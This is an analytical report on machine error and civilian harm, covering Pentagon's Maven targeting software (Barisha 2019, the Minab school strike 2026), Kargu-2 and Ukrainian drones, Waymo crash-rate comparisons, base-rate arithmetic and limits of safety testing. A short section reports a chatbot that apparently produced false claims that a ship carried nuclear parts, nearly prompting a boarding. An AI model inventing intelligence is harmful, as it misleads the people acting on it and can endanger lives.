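The next two cases involve Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The name covers several kinds of software, so a claim that "Maven" picked a target is easy to misunderstand. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the main parts.

Machine-learning detectors search drone and satellite images for objects such as vehicles, and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. Palantir's Maven Smart System platform displays these detections on a map with other intelligence. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. After a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, time and fuel. The user can then order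 the strike in the same program. A language model, until recently Anthropic's Claude, answers questions and searches for patterns in the data.

Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, and a wrong target can get through it in different ways. A detector might misclassify a bus as a missile launcher, or a language model might misread a report. But if a database already wrongly lists a building as a naval facility, the platform can pass on the error without any learned component having assessed the building.

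Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These are the latest figures the Pentagon has disclosed, and current versions may well be better. Like the accuracy figure for the Air Force's missile recogniser, these figures don't separate missed objects from false detections.

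The main attraction is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven Smart System needed about 20 people to match the performance of the more than 2,000 in the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS thinks the system can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. That would be true if the 2,000 people had spent nearly all their time gathering and moving data, and a former head of the programme says analysts used to spend 97% of their time that way. But someone who copies a record by hand may notice that it looks wrong, and this informal check disappears when software does the copying.

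### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press, according to the survivor, whom *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) calls Barakat. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. A Maven detector picked out the men's vehicle, which people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

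The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which may give the wrong idea of what the software did. As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander separately judged that the people inside were a threat. If the survivor is right about who they were, the most important error was probably human.

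Even so, the detector may have been a cause of the deaths, because without it people might not have noticed the vehicle in time to attack it. A better detector gives a commander more objects to judge, and so more chances to misjudge one. An army could therefore kill more civilians after improving its detectors if its ability to tell farm workers from fighters stayed the same.

The public record leaves out most of what an investigator would need, such as whether the software showed a plain "vehicle" label or something that suggested a threat, what else the commander knew, and how long the commander had to decide.

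### The Minab school, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) identifies them as two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were guided and accurate, and had not gone astray because of a malfunction. The fault was therefore probably in the choice of target.

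Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and lists at least 95 wounded. In April a local Iranian prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and Crootof gives at least 175. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The figures of 156 and 157 are the most reliable, because they come from later work that identified people individually. Of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls'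 school.

### An old record that nobody corrected

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying Washington Post reporting, says that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. US databases still listed the site as military.

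Bloomberg published the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry in September 2026, citing officials involved in it, and Torpey summarises its findings. A 2018 satellite image of the school shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the strike's planners never received the note.

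The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains how a note could get lost like this. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry. Target vetting, an optional procedure, checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a new campaign.

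According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that people disregarded them for "expediency". If this is true, the age of the data was known, and misinformed planners do not fully explain the failure.

US forces were also working quickly, striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. According to Bloomberg's sources, this pace left less time for extra confirmation. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm prevention staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody on any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

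### What staff expected of Maven

Users entered the Minab site into Maven Smart System along with other candidate targets, and the system recommended it for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the software. Some expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why they thought it would.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies.

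Palantir and the officials could both be right if staff relied on the software for a check that was never in its specification. The new functions show that the check was possible, but not that anyone had promised it before the strike. An investigator would need to see the training materials, the contract and the users' screens to determine who was responsible for the false expectation.

The reported expectation is also hard to reconcile with CNN's account of ignored alerts. Whether those alerts appeared in Maven or in a separate platform is unclear from the published accounts. If they were in Maven, some staff were expecting warnings that the software was already giving. If they were in a separate platform, planners who saw no warning in Maven may have assumed that somebody had already dealt with the problem.

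### Whether AI was to blame

Soon after the strike, several accounts blamed people rather than AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign held human analysts responsible. The US military has compiled its lists of fixed targets, such as the Minab base, over decades. Human reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

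Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than analysts, and even an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible for a system set up to look for schools, but no one has reported that the software in use had that task.

In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) considers AI's role unclear. He quotes a New York Times report in which officials called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. But he also describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The Decoder writes that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti writes that Claude's job was to scan and summarise documents, and that language models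 were far from making targeting decisions. Neither account establishes whether Claude processed any information about the Minab site.

Crootof thinks blaming the technology would be a mistake even if AI played a role, because the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed. She points to earlier US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. She writes that operators in both cases interpreted ambiguous information as confirming that the target was legitimate. These cases are good evidence that a military can make such errors without a system like Maven. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

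Much of this dispute is about the word "blame". Nobody has reported that a learned model misclassified an image of the school as a naval building. A correct database entry would very probably have prevented the strike, with or without Maven. Without Maven, the same wrong entry might still have led to an attack, but planners would have needed hours instead of minutes to prepare the target list, and somebody might have checked the entry. The March accounts also predate Bloomberg's, which lists overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. It therefore now looks too strong to claim either that AI had nothing to do with the strike or that AI chose the school by mistake.

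In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to the mission, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Acting recklessly is different from wanting to kill children, so the deaths can still count as unintended casualties, but they were foreseeable if the mission is right.

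### The unpublished findings

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026. A lack of information does not seem to explain the delay. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a US official told the Associated Press the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, says investigators sent findings to Central Command in April. By early July the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation.

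Later that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers were pressing the Pentagon to release its findings. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. Common Dreams then reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections.

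Until the report comes out, the only evidence for overreliance on Maven is what unnamed officials have said. Some of them may want to blame Palantir's software instead of their own commanders. Others may want to protect the company, since several former senior officers now work there. Outsiders could check the old wall, the painted playground and the names of the dead, so those details are much better established.

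Central Command has responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automatic comparison with public maps would probably have caught the Minab error. But no automatic check will catch every error, and if staff trusted Maven to flag stale data when it had no such function, they may trust it even more now that it does.

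### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

Torpey also mentions a case in which a learned system seems to have produced the false information itself. A US special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship.

The brief account of this near miss doesn't establish whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread a real document. The case differs from Minab in that a better database might not have helped, because the error apparently arose in the model's answer. Only a person who went back to the original intelligence could have caught it.

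### Kargu-2 drones in Libya

News outlets have often described a 2020 attack in Libya as the first time an autonomous weapon hunted down people. Their source is a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya, which describes how forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

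The popular version goes beyond what the experts reported. They described what the weapons were programmed to do, but didn't identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target or report that one had killed anybody. "Remotely engaged" could even mean that an operator was in control. The manufacturer's chief executive said in 2021 that the drone cannot attack unless an operator gives the command. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel published no flight records or other evidence that would refute him.

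Even if the strongest version were true, this would not be an unintended engagement, because the people attacked were the retreating soldiers the users wanted to attack. The case is relevant to the debate over whether machines should choose human targets at all, but it is not evidence that they choose the wrong ones.

### Automatic targeting in Ukraine

Ukraine seems a more likely place to find such errors, because both sides use huge numbers of drones and some of these have automatic target recognition. But there appears to be no well-documented public case in which a drone with this feature misidentified a person or object and attacked it. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because an attack drone usually destroys itself, its video may stop when jamming cuts the radio link, and neither army has much reason to publish its mistakes.

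Many of these drones also leave the choice of target to a person. The operator selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software only steers the drone towards it at the end of the flight. If the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, the operator misidentified it. The software would be at fault if it lost the vehicle and locked on to another one nearby, but a distant observer could hardly distinguish this from an ordinary miss.

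Ukrainian developers report that automatic recognition misses targets. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that it picks up fewer than half because of camouflage. Crootof describes a similar weakness in an American test, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. It failed to detect those who somersaulted, those who hid under a cardboard box and one who pretended to be a fir tree. An informed person would have noticed a walking cardboard box, so this is a clear example of divergence. But these errors mostly protect the weapon's intended targets, and they can't be used to estimate how often the same software would mistake a civilian for a soldier.

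### Which route each case followed

The table sorts the cases by the three routes to an unintended casualty.

| Case | Machine misjudgement | Wrong or missing data | Misplaced reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, by hand-written rules | Yes, no reply to the radio query | Yes |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | Yes, a false missile track | Yes, on a mode that fired automatically |
| Barisha, 2019 | None reported | Unknown | Unknown |
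| Minab, 2026 | None reported | Yes | Yes, according to unnamed officials |
| Chinese ship, 2026 (near miss) | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
| Kargu-2, 2020 | No error documented | No error documented | No error documented |
| Drones in Ukraine | Missed targets only | No case documented | No case documented |

None of the fatal cases clearly shows a learned system misjudging good data, the kind of error that laboratory experiments produce most easily. Such errors may rarely kill anyone in war, because people still choose most targets. They would also be the hardest for outsiders to discover. Journalists could use old satellite images to establish that the Minab building was a school, but such images can't show what label a detector displayed to a commander at Barisha.

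## Rates of harm in traffic and in war

To compare how often machines and people cause harm, researchers need a count of harmful events and a measure of the opportunities for them, such as miles driven or people observed. Waymo publishes both for its driverless taxis, but no comparable public record exists for targeting software.

### Waymo's crashes

The newest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types and compared the rate of each type with the rate for human drivers. Jang (2026) reports in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

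Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in five urban areas. Its published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Three serious crashes are very few. The uncertainty in that count alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

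The figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo starts with police-recorded crashes, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for unreported ones, which are about 32% of the total according to a federal study. Without that allowance, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would be around 700 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% lower.

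The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether the human rate counts crashes or vehicles. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's records count its own cars, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Across the United States, that rate was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, compared with 1.9 crashes. Using the lower figure would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to that of human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

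### A check from outside the company

Quartz reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluations because so much of the data comes from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provided one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

During those years, self-driving companies had to report almost any contact, while people often fail to report much worse crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. The driverless Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32, with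 a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

For crashes that injured someone, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Another seven Waymo crashes were of unknown severity. If all seven caused injuries, the ratio would rise to about 0.28.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study that relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, since other companies publish no comparable ones. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers.

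The crash descriptions, which Teoh and colleagues used to decide which vehicle had hit which, also come from the companies. Jang had a language model classify the same kind of descriptions for many operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had run into the other party, but the model classified only seven that way. People may be harder to mislead, but Jang relied on the points of contact because of this discrepancy. For every 100 rear-end crashes in which a driverless car was hit from behind, there were about 12 in which it hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. The comparison covered only crashes above a minimum severity, but it supports Teoh and colleagues' finding that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead.

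Waymo's cars appear to have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the size of the difference is less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's estimate includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, and the studies cover different areas and years. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.67, which is 90% below the higher estimate but only 47% below the lower one. The comparison with the lower estimate is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police.

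The results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could be from about 4% to 58%. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for people, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

### Roads, drivers and deaths

Neither comparison includes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo replies that its figures for human drivers come from the same counties and kinds of road. That makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how the cars would do elsewhere. Speed could also explain part of the IIHS result, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

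TechSpot points out that the average for human drivers includes distracted, tired and impaired ones. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are now. Comparing its cars with the average driver is right for predicting casualties if a taxi replaces a typical driver, but it doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re did at least compare Waymo's cars with newer vehicles, which have better safety features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those vehicles and 92% fewer than vehicles overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

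Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers'. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off in empty cars too, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty cars.

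Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare the death rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have about a one in three chance of no fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of fatal Waymo crashes in the study was only weak evidence that its cars are safer. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, which Waymo says is still too little driving to test deaths separately. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but nobody has measured one yet.

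### Safer on average

A fleet's crash rate can hide harm to one group, just like the accuracy of the pedestrian detector that missed every wheelchair user. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the people human drivers injure, a driverless fleet could double their risk of injury, reduce everyone else's by 82%, and still cut total injuries by 80%.

Crash rates also leave out failures that hurt no one. The Waymo taxis that passed stopped school buses didn't hit anyone, so those failures aren't in the figures above. And an injury crash counts the same whether the taxi stops after hitting a pedestrian or drives on with her underneath.

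Someone who cares only about the number of injuries should still prefer Waymo's record, even if human drivers would have avoided all 183 of its injury crashes, because they would have caused around a thousand others. The strange failures matter more for predicting what happens next, since a change in the software or the city could make a rare failure common. Waymo's totals combine many software versions. At the current rate of about 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a new version that tripled the rate would cause only about one every 30 million miles, so the fleet could drive for weeks before the first one.

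One company's safety record also doesn't show that another company's cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, compared early crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had 14 crashes, or 14.1 per million miles, close to the 15.5 per million for human Uber drivers. Cruise's had 44 crashes over a shorter distance, or about 60 per million miles. These figures include minor contacts, which human drivers may not have reported, so the comparison between the two driverless fleets is more reliable than the comparison with human drivers.

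### Somalia before and after Maven

For military software, the best public attempt at a before-and-after count concerns Maven's image detectors. According to Katrina Manson's book, they arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. In an analysis published by Airwars and the news site The Intercept in November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

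| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in the average to 0.52.

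The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would still produce a difference this large about one time in five. The analysis is therefore much stronger evidence for an increase in US strikes than for an increase in the risk to civilians from each strike.

Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. But the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without the software.

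Nobody outside the military can separate these causes, because the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi therefore concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The headline is true, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise.

The death counts are disputed. Defense One (2019) cites research by the think tank New America that found only 2 to 18 civilian casualties since 2017. In early 2020, Airwars counted 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars must have found more deaths since then or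 changed how it counts them.

Airwars relies heavily on local Somali media and social media. If these sources covered later strikes more thoroughly than earlier ones, some of the apparent rise would come from better reporting. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that strikes are also hard to attribute, and that the CIA neither confirms nor denies its own.

Later strikes will be even harder to study. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that the US command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

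### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Without usable death rates, people often judge targeting software by its accuracy. The latest public figures, from 2024, are about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's earliest models scored below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those earlier scores may not apply to Somalia, since the models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

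Even an up-to-date accuracy figure is not enough to work out how many of the people a system flags are civilians, because that also depends on how many of the people it observes are combatants. Suppose a system observes 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) are combatants. If it flags 90% of the combatants (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the civilians unflagged (its specificity), it will flag 90 combatants and 990 civilians. Only 8.3% of the 1,080 people it flags are combatants.

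In general, if b is the share of combatants, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

share of flagged people who are combatants = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

With the same classifier, this share changes enormously from place to place:

| Combatants among people observed | Combatants among people flagged |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

A classifier that correctly identifies 90% of combatants and 90% of non-combatants has an overall accuracy of 90%, whatever the mix of the two. If an army tested it on a front line where half the people were combatants, nine in ten of the people it flagged as combatants would be combatants. In a town where 1% were combatants, eleven in twelve of the people it flagged would not be. A program that never flagged anyone would have a higher overall accuracy in that town, at 99%.

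### Lavender's reported 10%

The best-known error rate for a military system is that of Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence about members of armed groups.

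The 10% figure is probably the share of people marked by Lavender who were wrongly marked. According to the magazine's sources, it came from checking a sample of people the system had already marked. If so, it already reflects the base rate, and writers who combine it with the base-rate example are wrong to conclude that nearly everyone marked was a civilian. For 37,000 people, a 10% error rate would still mean about 3,700 errors.

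When only 1% of the people observed are combatants, a system that detects 90% of them can wrongly flag only about one civilian in a thousand if 90% of its flags are to be correct. The system in the worked example wrongly flagged one civilian in ten. People could describe both systems as having "10% error", but in the same population the second would put about 100 times as many civilians at risk.

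A sample of marked people also can't show how many militants the system missed, and the result depends on who counts as a militant. If the checkers used the same faulty records as the software, they would repeat its errors. No published data would let outsiders settle the dispute between the officers and the army.

### The comparison with human error

Supporters of military AI argue that it could reduce civilian deaths because many happen when people misidentify targets, as US forces did in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Fewer civilians would die if software made misidentification rarer and nothing else changed. Palantir responded to the Somalia analysis by saying that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account of the response includes no evidence for this.

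The software could help without outperforming analysts. In the example with 1% combatants, suppose an analyst with the same sensitivity and specificity independently checks everyone the software flags. The analyst would confirm 81 combatants and 99 civilians, raising the share of correct flags from 8.3% to 45%. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the people both flagged would still be civilians.

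The condition that nothing else changes is harder to meet. When strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153, civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep total civilian deaths the same. Many taxi trips replace trips that someone else would have driven, but an army that finds targets faster may attack people it would otherwise never have noticed, as apparently happened at Barisha.

Testing the argument would require records of individual strikes, including whether the software was used, its output, what analysts had concluded before seeing that output, and whom the strike hit. Someone outside the unit that fired would have to establish who was hit. The records would also have to cover people whom the software or analysts flagged but the army did not attack, since records of strikes alone can't show how often a check prevented a mistake.

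The fairest comparison would give the software to randomly chosen units first, while all units followed the same rules for approving strikes. Researchers would need to compare both the harm per strike and the total harm over the same period. If civilians were harmed in one strike in five without the software and one in ten with it, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 200 strikes in each group, which the first day of the war with Iran alone would have provided.

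## How much a test can prove before deployment

Waymo could compare its injury rate with that of human drivers only after its cars had driven millions of miles on public roads. Before deployment, a developer has to predict the error rate from tests, and the rarer the errors must be, the more tests the developer needs.

### Trials without an error

Suppose a developer wants to show that a system errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that errs in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases would therefore pass with probability 0.999ⁿ, and a worse system would pass less often. The developer chooses n to make this probability at most 5%:

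0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

With 2,995 error-free trials, the developer can claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. For any small error rate p, the number of error-free trials needed is about 3/p, so claiming a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million.

If the test allows one error, the developer has to add the probability of exactly one error, n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹, and the required number of trials rises to about 4,740. The 5% limit holds only if the developer chooses the rule in advance. If they plan 2,995 trials, get one error and then continue to 4,740, a system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises to about 7.6%. Testing many versions raises this probability much more. If 20 versions all err in 1 in 1,000 cases and each gets its own 2,995 trials, the chance that at least one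 passes is 64%.

The test also fails many good systems. A system that errs in 1 in 2,000 cases, half the permitted rate, would complete it without an error only 22% of the time.

Three thousand trials are cheap for software that labels stored photographs. They are out of the question if every trial uses up a missile.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

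That is the minimum, since it assumes a perfect record. The report also calculates the distance for two harder claims:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

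The last row gives the distance a car that really is 20% better would have to drive to have an 80% chance of proving it. The required distance falls quickly as the improvement grows, which is why Waymo's large reduction in injuries was measurable.

The human benchmark is uncertain too. The death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched human drivers when its tests began might not match them by the end. The benchmark also depends on the roads and on what researchers count. The human drivers in the IIHS study were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, and showing that a car matched that rate would take about 135 million miles without a fatal crash.

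Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the first figure in the table, but the company drove them over years of service and with many software versions. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release, and their conclusion still seems right for deaths.

### One failure in ten billion hours

Engineers had the same problem with aircraft software long before self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average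 of about 114 years.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem, because the remaining bugs are the ones that rarely cause failures. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 fixes. But testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear.

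Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after a perfect test. For someone who begins with no idea how reliable the system is, they derive

chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 such hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. If the person wants to be 99% sure, the formula gives only about ten more hours.

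A person can justify more confidence only if they already have some, for example from experience with very similar designs. One of the researchers who later revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem made the same point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list. The researcher argued that nobody would put a car on the road without already having good reasons to think it safe, but that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

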